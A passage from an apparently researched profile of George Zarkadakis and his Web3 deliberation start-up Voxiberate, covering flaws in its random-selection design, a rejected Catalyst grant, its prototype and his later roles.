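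Two other planned features could have undermined the draw. Members were to log in anonymously, through a digital wallet or a decentralised identity, so someone with 20 wallets might have 20 chances of selection. The company also wanted to try letting members delegate their part in the deliberation. If many of them chose the same few well-known people, the assembly would no longer be a random sample.

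Voxiberate also hoped to sell to governments and companies. In one of its examples, a bank is considering a loan for a large infrastructure project in a developing country and fears local resistance. The bank pays for an assembly of the affected communities, the project's goals change, and local people accept the project. The example doesn't allow for the assembly telling the bank not to lend, which a genuine assembly might do.

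### What became of Voxiberate

Zarkadakis was chief executive of Voxiberate by March 2022, when it produced *A community engagement platform for democratic Web 3.0 governance*, an earlier version of the presentation. Anders Alm, a Norwegian-trained software developer, was chief technology officer. According to both presentations, Feline Quanta Ltd was incubating the start-up. The June version lists a Feline Quanta contact address for Zarkadakis, so he probably had a role there too.

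The team applied for $50,000 from Catalyst, a fund that supports projects on Cardano, but Lido Nation lists the bid as "not approved". Catalyst weights votes by how much of Cardano's currency each voter holds, so the proposal had to win the kind of vote that Voxiberate was criticising. The budget covered three months of labour, at $45 an hour for senior staff and $25 for the junior member. The $50,000 would have paid for at least 1,100 hours, or about 17 hours a week for each of the five people named in the plan.

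Voxiberate did build a prototype. According to the application, the first version had its core functions and AI engine in place, and the grant would have paid to connect it to Cardano and test it with a DAO in the third month. The application also claims a partnership with the city of Miami but doesn't say what the city had agreed to do. By September 2022, a "customer organization" had replaced the DAO in Zarkadakis's slides as the body the assembly reported to, which suggests the company was looking for a wider market. Neither the application nor the presentations report a completed trial or any other investment, and it is unclear whether the company later closed.

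### His role now

Some profiles of Zarkadakis are out of date. In August 2026 the Atlantic Council listed him as a former fellow but still described him as leading Willis Towers Watson's British practice, which he had left more than four years earlier. The World Economic Forum's text about Towers Watson was also still online that month.

His latest dated post is a senior fellowship at the Atlantic Council. The insurance broker Marsh described him as a senior fellow there in December 2022, when it reprinted *How will Web3 impact the future of work*. The last dated mention of him as Voxiberate's chief executive is from September 2022. His article on algorithms and religious icons came out in 2024, but none of the profiles lists a dated job or fellowship after 2022.
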